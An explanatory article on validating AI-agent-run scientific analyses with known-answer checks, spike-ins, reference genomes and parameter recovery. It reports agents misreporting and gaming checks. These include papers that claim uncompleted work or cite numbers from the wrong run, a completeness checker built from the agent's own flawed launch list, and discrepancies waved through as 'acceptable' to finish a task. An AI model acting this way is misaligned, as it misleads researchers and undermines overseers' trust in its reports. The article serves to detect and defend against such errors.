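# Known-answer checks and positive controls for validating AI-run scientific analyses

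## What is a known-answer check, and why do AI-run analyses need one?

In a known-answer check, someone runs an analysis on an input whose correct result is known in advance, then compares the output with that result. Clinical laboratories are a familiar example. The US federal rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* require them to measure samples of known content each day they test patients, and to withhold patients' results until the known samples give correct results. Astronomers, statisticians and software testers use similar checks.

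Known-answer checks now matter for artificial intelligence because language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, writes code and runs it, carry out whole scientific analyses. In an AI-run analysis, such an agent chooses or writes the steps and runs them on the data. Some of the agent's mistakes are easy to spot because the program crashes or the output file is missing. A silent error is harder to spot because it produces a wrong but normal-looking table or number, with no crash or warning.

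### A sample of 10 units

Suppose a technician weighs out a substance and dissolves it to make a sample that holds 10 units per litre. The technician dilutes it twofold, as with every sample, and an instrument takes a raw reading. A pipeline, the chain of programs and settings that turns raw data into a result, subtracts the background, converts the remainder into a concentration and doubles it to correct for the dilution. This sample is a positive control, an input containing a known effect that a working pipeline must find. Before running it, the laboratory sets a tolerance, the largest difference from the known answer that still counts as a pass, which here is 0.5 units. If f is the pipeline, x₀ the control, y₀ its known answer and τ the tolerance, the check passes when |f(x₀) − y₀| ≤ τ.

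If an agent rewrites the pipeline and leaves out the doubling, the control reads 5 instead of 10 and fails. A river-water sample that holds 7 units reads 3.5, which looks plausible, so the sample result alone wouldn't reveal the error.

If the agent instead leaves out the background subtraction, every result is 0.4 units too high, and the control reads 10.4 and passes. To catch this mistake, the laboratory needs a negative control, an input that contains no effect, in which a working pipeline must not report effects more often than its stated error rate. A blank of pure water would reveal the mistake by reading 0.4, above the 0.1 the laboratory allows. The blank would have missed the lost doubling, though, because zero stays zero whether or not it is doubled. Laboratories with many reference samples keep a truth set, the list of correct answers for all of them, which also lets them check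 whether the pipeline goes wrong at concentrations far from 10.

Both controls require someone to know what is in the sample. Weaker knowledge is also useful, and is often all a researcher has.

| Evidence | What it needs | In the example | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known answer | An input whose correct output someone fixed beforehand | The 10-unit sample must read 9.5 to 10.5 | That inputs unlike the control come out right |
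| A known absence | An input that certainly contains no effect | The blank must read below 0.1 | That the pipeline finds an effect when there is one; a program that always prints zero passes |
| A known relation between outputs | A rule for how the output must change when the input changes | Diluting a sample tenfold must cut its result to a tenth | That either result is right; without the doubling both are half of what they should be, and the ratio still holds |
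| A known bound | A limit set by physics, arithmetic or definition | No result below zero or above what water can dissolve | Any error that stays inside the limits; 3.5 is as possible as 7 |

Only the known answer catches the missing doubling. It is also the hardest of the four to find, since most research is on questions nobody has answered.

Setting the true answer and the tolerance is easy for a weighed sample but takes more care for a long analysis. Li and Ho (2026) show how to do it in *GeneBench*, using 103 simulated problems in genetics and neighbouring fields. In one problem, the agent receives data on 520 people invited to a study and must find which of 60 genetic variants has the strongest link to untreated LDL cholesterol. Statins have lowered some of the measurements, people with high cholesterol were more likely to come for the blood test, and two variants have faulty data. An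 analysis that corrects for all of this identifies variant 42, with an effect of 9.96 mg/dL per copy and an average of 123.09 mg/dL.

Those figures are what a correct analysis recovers from these data. They may differ from the simulator's input values because chance shifts even the best estimate, so a check against the input values could fail a sound analysis. Li and Ho also ran plausible wrong analyses on purpose, to confirm that each one missed the answer by a clear margin. Without that step, the tolerance (how far a result can be from the answer and still pass) is a guess. Tightening it raises the detection rate, the share of faulty analyses flagged, but also tends to raise the false-alarm rate, the share of sound analyses flagged.

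### The control and the data must pass through the same code

A correct result on the known case, f(x₀), is evidence about the real result, f(x), only if the same procedure f produced both. All controls depend on this condition. US rules require laboratories to test control materials "in the same manner as patient specimens". According to the eCFR, laboratories that replace a critical part or change all the reagents must also rerun the controls before they resume testing patients.

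Each time an agent edits its script, it replaces a critical part of the analysis, and it may do so many times in an afternoon. For example, an agent might write a script and run the control, which passes with a result of 10.1. It then opens the real data, finds dates in a second format, and adds a line to handle them, but the new line drops a third of the rows. The control tested only the earlier version of the script, so it could not have caught this error.

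The simple remedy is to freeze the script, run the control and the real data through it with the same settings and software versions, and repeat both runs after any edit. It also helps if the agent cannot tell which input is the control, because an agent with access to the expected number can write code that returns it.

When the agent makes some of the judgements, "the same settings" for a control must include the same instructions. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave three commercial agents the same 160 simulated series of monthly investment returns and varied a single sentence about earlier research. When told that forecasting was very unlikely to work, Claude Opus 5.5 concluded in 32% of cases that its own forecast would beat the historical average, compared with 61% when told that earlier research pointed to a real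 signal. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 34% and 87%. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), changing the assigned persona led agents to report divergent, often opposing, conclusions from the same data. A control that an agent analysed under a neutral prompt therefore provides little evidence about a real analysis whose prompt mentions what the researcher hopes to find.

### Validating the script and validating the agent

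If the frozen script passes, the researcher has evidence that it works and can use it on similar data as long as nobody changes it. But one pass is only weak evidence that the agent will write an equally good script next time.

To validate the agent, someone has to start it afresh many times on inputs with known answers and count how often it succeeds. If it succeeds in all of 20 independent runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

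This matters because agents' code varies from one attempt to the next. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six language models an ordinary data analysis task: combine twelve yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, find the people who were reappointed, and fit a regression. They ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompting style and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) ten times. Estimates differed between runs of the same combination, even at temperature zero, though the outputs nearly always had the right columns and plausible values. Small choices in preparing the data, such as how to sort records, break ties and treat missing names, caused differences large enough to change the sign of the regression slope. Most runs still showed no significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to report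 one. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which also had no chance to review and revise their output.

Newer agents with that chance still give varying results. In Liu's experiment, two runs on the same data reached different verdicts 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. Li and Ho ran their problems repeatedly. On about a third of them, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting found the right answer in some runs but fewer than half, so seeing one correct run could give someone the wrong idea of how reliable the agent was.

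Some of the variation arises before the agent writes any code. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent wrote 30 research plans from one document. The plans shared a core but differed in the physical models and methods they proposed. The researchers then held the plan fixed and measured the consistency of the later analysis separately, which helps show where the variation arises.

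When AI runs disagree, a known answer is needed to tell a defensible difference from an error. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes AI analysts that reach different but defensible conclusions from the same data, as teams of human analysts also do. Agreement between runs is weak evidence that they are correct, because they can all make the same mistake.

For a single published result, a researcher only needs to validate the frozen script, which takes much less work than validating the agent. A laboratory that plans to give an agent new datasets every week has to validate the agent itself, and repeat the validation when the model behind it changes. This can happen without notice. Liu could access two of the models only under undated names, so the supplier could switch versions without changing the name. Liu also suggests reducing the problem by letting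 the agent search for a forecasting model, then testing that model with a fixed rule that runs outside the agent, on data the agent had no access to. A researcher can then validate this last step like any ordinary script.

### How common silent errors are

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, audited the failures of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own plan. They ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from three public benchmarks, and it scored zero on 580. In 405 of those runs (70% of the failures and 38% of all tasks), it returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure.

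The audit sorted the errors into five categories: wrong scope or selection of data, wrong transformation, wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data. Choosing the wrong data was the most common, occurring in 17.6% of the tasks for which DS-STAR produced an output. Wrong transformations occurred in 12.4%. In one case, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the tables without specifying how to match their rows, so the program paired every row in one table with every row in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

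The same researchers built RADAR, a system that checks operations as the agent proposes them. It blocks a join like that one until the agent states how the rows correspond. It also rejects a search for "United States" in a column known to contain only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR made 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, but the two systems also differ in how they find and read their sources, so that gap overstates the effect of the checks. A fairer comparison is with RADAR itself when its runtime checks, feedback and repairs are switched off. That version made 377 silent errors, so these features together account for a reduction of 88, or a little under a quarter.

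Transformation errors fell from 12.4% under DS-STAR to 3.7% under RADAR, while errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This difference is expected, because a join without a key conflicts with something the system can observe, whereas data from the wrong year can pass through every operation without a conflict. The auditors could count such errors only because the benchmarks came with correct answers. These figures are for one inexpensive model on benchmark tasks, so they don't give an error rate for science in general.

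Stronger models also produce plausible but faulty work on open research problems. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon and other institutions, had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. No reference answers existed, so the scientists behind the original work set conditions that a trustworthy paper had to meet, and an AI judge compared each paper with its code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed on integrity. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed; many papers had several of these defects. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

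The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition, and the judge was itself GPT-6 Astra. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second judge, built on Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, while the first judge had passed 6. The exact count of 114 therefore depends on the judge, but even the more lenient one failed more than half of its sample.

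Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers by hand. Of 53 reported numbers without proper support, 47 were real values from the agent's own files, attached to the wrong experiment, model or statistic. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that value came from the baseline run. A test that only checked whether a number occurred somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. So even when a script passes its control, the paper can still report a number from another run. The same-code condition has to extend to the write-up, and each reported figure must come from the output of the script that passed.

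Agents do check their own work, but leniently. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had treated a limited check as proof of more than it covered, or had accepted a result despite contrary evidence. Li and Ho found a similar problem with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In most failed runs, the relevant warning sign appeared in the model's written reasoning, but the model continued the analysis without making the necessary correction.

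The clearest example in *Into the Unknown* comes from Claude Fable 5, which planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each but wrote a launch program that included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a completeness checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. If the list had come from the original plan, the count would have been 41 of 45.

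## How do spike-ins and reference samples test a sequencing pipeline?

If a check's expected answer comes from the analysis being tested, the check repeats the analysis's mistakes. Biologists who sequence DNA and RNA can get an independent expected answer by using molecules whose sequence and amount they already know. They either add these molecules to a real sample as a spike-in or sequence them separately as a reference sample.

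Most sequencing machines read short stretches of DNA, so technicians first break the DNA into fragments and attach tags that let the machine read them. They call the resulting mixture a library. If the material is RNA, they also copy it into DNA. The machine then produces millions of reads, each giving the order of the bases (A, C, G and T) in one fragment. A program called an aligner finds the place in a reference genome that best matches each read. To measure how active genes are, another program counts the reads that fall within each gene, using a file called an annotation that lists where every gene starts and ends. To find mutations, a variant caller looks for positions where the reads differ from the reference genome. An agent can choose a wrong file or setting at any of these steps and still get a full table of results.

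### Known amounts of RNA

The first RNA spike-ins to gain general acceptance came from the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC), according to the review *Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling*. The set contains 92 RNA molecules between 250 and 2,000 bases long, at concentrations spanning a millionfold range. Their sequences come from microbes or are artificial, so their reads rarely match human genes. Less than 0.01% of reads matched the human genome when Jiang, Schlesinger and colleagues sequenced an early version of the set on its own in *Synthetic spike-in standards for RNA-seq experiments*.

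A technician adds a small measured volume of the ERCC mixture to the sample before preparing the library, so the added molecules go through the same copying, breaking and sequencing as the sample's own RNA. The analyst adds the ERCC sequences to the reference genome, runs the pipeline, and plots the observed abundance of each ERCC molecule against its known concentration. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the ERCC molecules account for only about 2% of the reads. The control reads are in the same file as the sample's reads, so the same code processes both unless an agent filters out the ERCC reads early and processes them separately.

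Both axes of the plot are logarithmic because the concentrations vary so much. The number of reads from one kind of RNA molecule, N, is roughly k × c × L, where c is the molecule's concentration, L is its length and k depends on how much sequencing the laboratory did. Length matters because a longer molecule breaks into more fragments, as Athanasiadou, Neymotin and colleagues (2019) explain in *A complete statistical model for calibration of RNA-seq counts using external spike-ins*. Dividing N by L removes this effect, and the points should then lie along a line with a slope of 1. Jiang and colleagues measured a slope of 0.95. At that slope, a millionfold difference in concentration would appear as about a 500,000-fold difference.

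If an agent doesn't divide counts by length, a 2,000-base molecule gets four times the count of a 500-base molecule at the same concentration, and the agent reports the longer one as four times as abundant. On the plot, long molecules fall above the line and short ones below it.

A summary statistic can hide this pattern. Leaving out the length correction lowers the correlation between observed and known abundance only from 1 to about 0.99 if the concentrations span a millionfold range, the lengths span an eightfold range, and both are spread evenly on a log scale and unrelated to each other. An agent that reports "r = 0.99, control passed" hasn't ruled out a fourfold error. Jiang and colleagues warn that, over such a wide range, even a very high correlation can obscure significant variation. A better tolerance limits how far each molecule may lie from the line, for example to within a factor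 of two.

The ERCC molecules can also serve as negative controls. Each has a known direction, so a read from the opposite strand must be an error. Jiang and colleagues found such errors in 0.7% of fragments, which gives a background level for judging whether a real gene produces RNA from its opposite strand. If an agent gives the counting program the wrong strand setting, the program assigns nearly all the ERCC reads to the wrong strand, and their counts fall almost to zero.

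Ambion sells the 92 molecules in two mixes, with different concentrations, for experiments that compare two conditions. Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014) describe the design in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*. The molecules form four groups of 23, with Mix 1 to Mix 2 concentration ratios of 4:1, 1:1, 2:3 and 1:2. If a technician adds Mix 1 to the treated samples and Mix 2 to the untreated ones, the second group should show no difference and the other three should show differences of known size and direction. If an agent mistakenly divides untreated by treated, it will report the first group as 1:4 instead of 4:1.

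A control can fail for reasons other than a software fault. Jiang and colleagues failed to detect six ERCC molecules in a library made only of spike-ins. Five were so rare that chance could explain their absence. The sixth had an over 99% chance of appearing, but it was only 274 bases long and may have been lost when the technicians selected fragments by size. Two other molecules gave odd amounts in some mixtures, and results from other measurement methods also raised doubts about them. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the mixtures had been prepared incorrectly, which would make the "known" answer wrong. Before changing a pipeline to fit a control, an analyst needs to consider whether the control molecule could have appeared and whether its stated concentration is right.

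### Errors in the human part of the reference

ERCC reads match sequences that the analyst adds to the reference, each with its own annotation entry. Jiang and colleagues consider this an advantage because uncertainty about human genes cannot affect the measurements. However, it also means ERCC controls cannot detect mistakes in the human annotation.

For example, an agent might align reads to the 2013 version of the human genome but count them using an annotation made for the 2009 version. Many genes have different coordinates in the two versions, so the program would count reads from the wrong places, but every ERCC count would still be correct.

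Reference samples of human RNA can test whether a pipeline's measurements of real human genes are proportional to the amount of RNA present. The Sequencing Quality Control project sent four samples to laboratories around the world. Sample A was a standard human reference RNA, sample B came from human brain, and samples C and D mixed A and B in ratios of 3:1 and 1:3. If A and B contribute equal amounts of usable RNA per unit volume, a gene with 100 units in A and 20 in B should have 80 in C and 40 in D.

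The mismatched annotation would pass this test too, because reads from the wrong stretch of the genome also mix in those proportions. Catching it requires a separate measurement of the same genes. Risso and colleagues had one for 698 genes, from an earlier project that used qRT-PCR, a laboratory method that measures genes individually without counting sequencing reads.

### Correcting the data with spike-ins

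Some researchers use spike-ins to correct their data as well as to check it. Samples yield different numbers of reads, so analysts normalize the counts, which means rescaling them to make samples comparable. The usual methods assume that most genes are equally active in all samples. Athanasiadou and colleagues cite an exception in which 90% of RNA transcripts were more abundant than normal in cells with too much of the cancer-related protein c-Myc.

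Spike-ins can reveal a change in the total amount of RNA per cell. Suppose each cell of type B makes twice as much of every RNA as a cell of type A, and a technician adds the same amount of spike-in per cell. If the spike-in makes up 2% of the reads from A, it makes up about 1% of the reads from B. Rescaling the counts so that the spike-ins match restores the twofold difference, which the usual normalization methods would erase.

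Risso and colleagues concluded that ERCC controls were too unreliable for standard forms of this correction. In one of the two datasets they examined, the spike-ins made up a larger share of the reads in brain RNA samples than in standard reference RNA samples at every sequencing centre. In the other, they made up a larger share in treated zebrafish than in untreated ones. Between two untreated zebrafish libraries, the differences in the spike-ins did not match those in the genes. Rescaling to the spike-ins would have made genes in general look more active in one of these untreated libraries than in the other.

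Differences in the spike-ins' share between tissues or treatments may reflect real differences in how much RNA the cells contain, as the twofold example shows. Athanasiadou and colleagues make this point about their own data. The difference between the two untreated libraries is stronger evidence of a problem, because they did not differ in treatment. Athanasiadou and colleagues suggest that errors in pipetting, dilution or counting cells may explain some of the variation in earlier work.

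Lun, Calero-Nieto and colleagues measured the pipetting error directly, in *Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization for analyses of single-cell RNA sequencing* (2017). They put one mouse cell in each well of a plate and added two sets of spike-ins. In some wells they pipetted the sets separately, and in others they added them already mixed. Pipetting errors can change the ratio between the two sets only when someone adds them separately. The variance of the pipetting step is therefore half the difference between the variances of the log ratio in the two groups of wells:

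σ²(volume) = [variance(separate) − variance(premixed)] / 2

That variance was small compared with the other variation in the experiment. The researchers estimated that differences in how the two sets behaved could cause scaling errors of at most about 8%, while the scaling typically changed counts by 30% or more. They concluded that the correction was reliable enough for routine use on single cells. But the 8% figure comes from comparing two sets of synthetic molecules, and synthetic RNA may differ more from a cell's own RNA.

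Athanasiadou and colleagues also defend spike-ins, but they found that the amount added can vary. They made six libraries from the same RNA and needed correction factors between 0.74 and 1.14 to make them comparable. For their sea squirt embryos, which yielded only 800 cells per sample, the factors ranged from 0.57 to 1.48. They recommend replacing hand pipetting with robots.

The outcome also depends on the analysis method. Risso and colleagues got reasonable results from the same ERCC data with their own technique, which estimates several sources of unwanted variation instead of applying one scaling factor. *Transcriptome-wide profiling of acute stress induced changes in ribosome occupancy level* used that technique with a different set of spike-ins and preserved an expected overall shift, while a common method that doesn't use spike-ins produced many false positives.

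Much of this dispute matters less for known-answer checks. If a pipette delivers 20% too much of an ERCC mixture, the amounts of all 92 molecules rise by the same proportion, so the slope of the line, the effect of length and the error rate by strand stay the same. The extra volume does affect a check on the total amount of RNA, so that check needs a wider tolerance.

Once an agent has rescaled the data to make the spike-ins match, their agreement is no longer evidence that the pipeline works. The same applies to other corrections based on spike-ins. Zook, Samarov and colleagues (2012), in *Synthetic spike-in standards improve run-specific systematic error analysis for DNA and RNA*, used spike-ins to correct the quality scores that sequencing machines assign to each base. This improved the scores' accuracy by an average of 5 units, or about a threefold change in the estimated chance of error.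 Anyone testing the corrected scores has to leave some of the spike-in molecules out of the correction.

### Sequins

ERCC molecules are simpler than human genes because each has only one version. A human cell usually cuts sections out of an RNA molecule and joins the remaining pieces, a process called splicing, and one gene can produce several versions, or isoforms. Researchers at the Garvan Institute in Sydney developed more realistic controls called sequins, short for "sequencing spike-ins". *Spliced synthetic genes as internal controls in RNA-seq experiments*, by Hardwick, Chen and colleagues, describes a set that represents full-length spliced RNA.

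Sequins also come in mixes with known differences. *The long and the short of it*, a study of methods for comparing gene activity, used 76 synthetic genes. Compared with mix A, mix B had more of 21 genes and less of 23, and the other 32 served as negative controls. The proportions of isoforms also differed between the mixes in 28 genes, and a pipeline that only adds up reads for each gene would miss those differences.

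DNA sequins represent mutations. They are made by reversing the order of the bases in a stretch of human DNA, so that GATTTC becomes CTTTAG. The reversed sequence keeps the same share of each base and the same run of three Ts, features that affect how well a machine can read it. But its reads don't match the original place in the human genome, so a program can separate them from the patient's own. Also swapping each base for its partner would make the reads match again, because it would produce the opposite strand of the same human DNA.

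*Chiral DNA sequences as commutable controls for clinical genomics* found that these mirrored sequences behave like their human counterparts. The study made sequins for 94 cancer mutations and mixed them into a simulated tumour sample, where the mutated version made up between 0.1% and 100% of the copies. A mutation in the gene *TP53*, for example, was present at 6.25%. A second mixture contained only the normal versions, like a sample of healthy tissue.

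An agent might take a filter from an analysis of inherited variants, which usually appear in about half or all of the reads, and discard any variant found in fewer than 20% of them. In a tumour sample, the filter would remove many real mutations and leave a clean-looking list. It would also remove the *TP53* sequin and every other sequin below 20%, so the analyst could see where detection stops. Sequins would not reveal an error in the human annotation, because they have their own reference sequences, as ERCC molecules do.

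### Mutations added to the data

Physical spike-ins must be added before sequencing. If an agent receives data from an experiment that had none, an analyst can edit the reads instead, changing a base at a chosen position in a chosen share of them. The pipeline should then report a mutation there at that frequency. This tests only the steps after the edit, so it doesn't check library preparation or the sequencing machine.

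BamSurgeon is the standard tool for such edits. It changes the reads and then realigns them. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a collection of case studies by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes HelixForge, a competing tool that the company MinosAI built with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Codex. HelixForge edits the reads in place on a graphics processor and skips the second alignment.

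The second alignment can make the re-aligned reads distinguishable from the rest. An aligner gives each read a mapping quality, a score for how likely the read is to be in the right place. These scores normally vary, but the re-aligned reads tend to have similar ones. A variant caller tuned on such data could detect the unusual scores instead of the mutations, then do worse on real patients than its test results suggest.

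MinosAI ran BamSurgeon and HelixForge on the same real genome, using each to add 100 single-base changes and 5 short insertions or deletions to a region of 10 million bases. About 1,971 of BamSurgeon's edited reads per run, nearly all of them, had the telltale pattern, compared with an average of 0.4 reads for HelixForge. The average error in mutation frequency was 0.076 for BamSurgeon and 0.034 for HelixForge. At BamSurgeon's average error, a mutation requested at 0.20 might appear at 0.12 or 0.28, and a variant caller that measured the actual frequency correctly would seem to be wrong. Several of BamSurgeon's insertions and deletions had almost no supporting reads, so a caller that reported nothing there would be marked down for a sound result. Scoring a pipeline against the frequencies found in the edited reads, instead of the requested ones, would avoid many of these scoring errors.

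MinosAI owns HelixForge and has not released its code, so outsiders cannot inspect how it works. The results cover one person's DNA and one region. Li and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, did not independently reproduce all the case studies' results. The comparison also favours HelixForge because it looks for traces of re-alignment, and HelixForge doesn't re-align. A real mutation is in the read when the aligner first places the read, and it can lower the mapping quality. Keeping the mapping quality from before the edit could therefore make the data unrealistic in a different way.

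DNA has two strands, and a genuine mutation should appear in reads from both. While the agents were building HelixForge, the team used an audit to check this balance, but an early version raised a false alarm because of how it handled downsampling, the random removal of reads to reduce the amount of data. The agents responded by changing the editing code, although the fault was in the audit. Running the audit first on unedited reads could have prevented this, because the editing code cannot cause an alarm there.

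In another case, the agents' early code mishandled overlapping insertions and deletions, producing plausible but incorrect genomes. Anyone using those genomes as a truth set would have blamed their own pipeline for the differences. The team changed the program to stop with an error when it cannot make an edit safely.

### Genome in a Bottle

A reference sample of human DNA can test the parts of the human genome that artificial sequences leave out. The Genome in a Bottle consortium, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides samples from a few people and lists of their genetic variants. A laboratory can sequence the DNA or give an agent existing reads from it.

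Nobody knew these people's variants beforehand, so the consortium worked them out by sequencing the same DNA with several technologies and analysing the results with several aligners and variant callers. It generally accepted a result when the methods agreed, and otherwise looked for signs of a known weakness, such as a machine that miscounts long runs of the same base, and gave less weight to the affected data. Some of the samples come from families, which allows a further check because nearly all of a child's variants should also occur in a parent.

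Some regions are too repetitive or inconsistent for this to work, so the consortium publishes a map of high-confidence regions with each truth set. The truth set is meant to be complete within those regions, and any extra variant that a pipeline reports there counts as a false call. Calls elsewhere aren't scored, so a pipeline can make errors there without lowering its score. Version 4.2.1 of the truth set for small variants covers seven people. For one of them, known as HG002, the consortium has since worked on a truth set based on a nearly complete genome assembly, which covers more of the repetitive regions.

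Analysts usually report two measures. Recall is the share of true variants that the pipeline finds, and precision is the share of its reported variants that are true. Suppose the high-confidence regions contain 1,000 true variants, and a pipeline finds 980 of them and reports 10 others that are false:

- recall = 980 / 1,000 = 98%
- precision = 980 / (980 + 10) = 99%

The F1 score is a common way to combine them. It is twice the number of true variants found, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the missed variants and the false calls. Here it is 1,960 / 1,990, or 98.5%.

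A single score can hide a complete failure on one type of variant. If 100 of the 1,000 variants are insertions and deletions, a pipeline that finds every single-base change but misses all the others has a recall of 90%, a precision of 100% and an F1 score of 94.7%. Reporting the types separately shows that the recall for insertions and deletions is zero.

The comparison itself can go wrong, much as the faulty strand audit did. If a stretch of DNA reads AAAA and one A is missing, different programs may record the deletion at different positions. A script that matches variants by position alone will then count one correct call as both a miss and a false call. Another problem arises because many laboratories sequence only the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. If an agent compares those results with the truth set for the whole genome, recall will be close to zero however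 good the pipeline is. The agent must first limit the truth set to the regions the laboratory sequenced.

### Mock microbial communities

To study microbes in soil, water or the gut, researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample and estimate how much each species contributes. They can test this process with a mock community, a mixture of known species in known proportions. They can mix either whole cells or extracted DNA, and the two mixtures test different steps.

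Suppose a technician mixes equal numbers of cells from two species with genomes of the same size. One species has thin cell walls and releases 90% of its DNA during extraction, while the other has tough walls and releases only 30%. The extracted DNA is then 75% from the first species and 25% from the second. A pipeline that reports these percentages has analysed the DNA correctly, but they don't match the 50% of cells that came from each species.

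Comparing a DNA mixture with a cell mixture shows where the bias arises. If equal amounts of extracted DNA come out as 50% and 50%, but equal numbers of cells come out as 75% and 25%, the problem is in the extraction. Without the DNA mixture, an agent might try to make the control pass by adjusting software that was working properly.

Genome size also matters, for the same reason that length matters with RNA. If one species has a genome of 6 million bases and another has 2 million, equal numbers of genomes produce three times as many reads from the first species. An agent that reports shares of reads as shares of cells makes the same mistake as one that omits the length correction.

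*Synthetic microbe communities provide internal reference standards for metagenome sequencing and analysis* describes sequins, which are synthetic DNA standards, for metagenome sequencing. They cover about a 32,000-fold range of concentrations, and when the researchers sequenced them without any natural DNA, the measured amounts followed the known ones with a slope of 1.04. Because sequins are DNA, they can be added to each sample as an internal control, but they cannot show how well the extraction step opened the cells.

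### AI agents on known genomes and planted mutations

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on some of these materials. Its ten tasks include finding variants in the exome of NA12878, a Genome in a Bottle sample, and counting RNA transcripts in simulated data. In another task, the agent gets real sequencing data from a family of 17 and must find a disease mutation that was added to three siblings' data.

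Claude Opus 4.5 completed every step of all ten tasks, and several other leading models completed more than 90%. But these rates mostly show whether the agents produced the expected files, because the researchers told the AI grader, GPT-5.1, to prioritize completion over correctness. Their grading system included an F1 score for the Genome in a Bottle task, but their main results are completion rates, so a score of 100% doesn't show how many variants an agent found or missed. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

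The researchers ran GPT-5.2 four times on most of the tasks. In the search for the disease mutation, it reported the same variant each time. In the simulated RNA task, it used basic settings in two runs, kept duplicate sequences in another, and switched on two bias corrections in the fourth. The counts from different runs still had a correlation of 1.000. As with the ERCC plot, the counts could still be wrong, since doubling every count would not change the correlation. The true counts are known in this task, so comparing each count with its true value would be a stronger test.

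The researchers also damaged some of the input files. The agent noticed in seven of the ten tasks, but it didn't always stop when it did. On the Genome in a Bottle data, it identified the damage and then looked for a way to continue. In the family task, it didn't notice that the sample information was scrambled, and it produced an incorrect result. In a test with misleading extra files, it chose a viral database for a bacterial task. Running a mock community of known bacteria with the same database would have exposed that mistake. The researchers tried each kind of disruption only once per task, so the counts are a rough guide.

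These agents also had internet access, and the truth set for NA12878 is public. To test an agent's own analysis, a laboratory needs to block the agent's access to the answers and use a separate program to score the results.

Li and colleagues' collection gives another reason to keep the scoring separate. Philip Ewels, of the software company Seqera, used agents to rewrite a group of quality-control tools for RNA sequencing. The agents nearly always noticed small differences between their output and the original tools' output, but tended to declare them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" so that they could finish the task. Ewels used an external set of tests to decide whether the output was correct. The initial work took days, and refining the code until it matched took another month.

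## Can a fitted model recover the values that were put into simulated data?

Researchers estimate quantities such as a growth rate or the strength of a preference by fitting a statistical model to data. They can't add a known amount of these quantities to a sample, but they can test the fit by choosing a value, simulating the data it would produce, and checking whether the model recovers it.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how far a thermometer's readings are from the true temperature. Thermometers from the same factory have errors centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. This distribution is the prior, which describes what is known about a parameter before anyone looks at the data. A technician then compares the thermometer once with an accurate one, and the comparison adds random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The likelihood gives the probability of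 the observed difference for each possible error. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to get the posterior, the distribution of plausible errors after the comparison.

If θ is the thermometer's error and y is the observed difference, then:

θ ~ N(0, 1) and y | θ ~ N(θ, 1), so θ | y ~ N(y/2, 1/2)

The second number in each bracket is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If y is 1.2, the posterior has a mean of 0.6 degrees and a standard deviation of √(1/2), or about 0.71. Its 90% interval runs from −0.56 to 1.76.

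Most models have no such formula for the posterior, so researchers use a sampler, a program that generates many random values, called draws, from the posterior. The middle 90% of the draws give a 90% interval. An agent may write the model, the sampler or both, and if the code is faulty, the draws usually still look plausible.

### Parameter recovery

Parameter recovery tests a model in four steps:

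1. Choose true values for the parameters.
2. Simulate a dataset with the same size and design as the real one.
3. Fit the model with the script that will analyse the real data.
4. Compare the estimates and intervals with the true values, then repeat with other values.

Fitting a model to data simulated with known parameter values shows which parameters it can estimate reliably from such data. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, used 20 recovery runs per condition. The fitted model recovered the parameter behind the main comparison well enough, but recovered two others poorly. An agent that reported all three estimates with equal confidence would mislead its readers.

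One successful recovery is weak evidence, though. Suppose an agent's code uses 1/2 as the standard deviation of the thermometer's posterior, when 1/2 is the variance. The mean is still right, but for y = 1.2 the 90% interval runs from −0.22 to 1.42, which is too narrow. Over many simulated thermometers, these intervals contain the true error only about 76% of the time, so a single check would miss the fault about three times in four.

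A single recovery test can also make a faulty program look better than a correct one. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) shows this with the same model. Suppose the true error is 0, but an unusually noisy comparison gives 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so its 80% interval misses the true value. A program that wrongly sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.24, so its interval easily contains the true value. The paper prints the variances, 0.5 and 5, as the standard deviations, so experts can make the thermometer mistake too.

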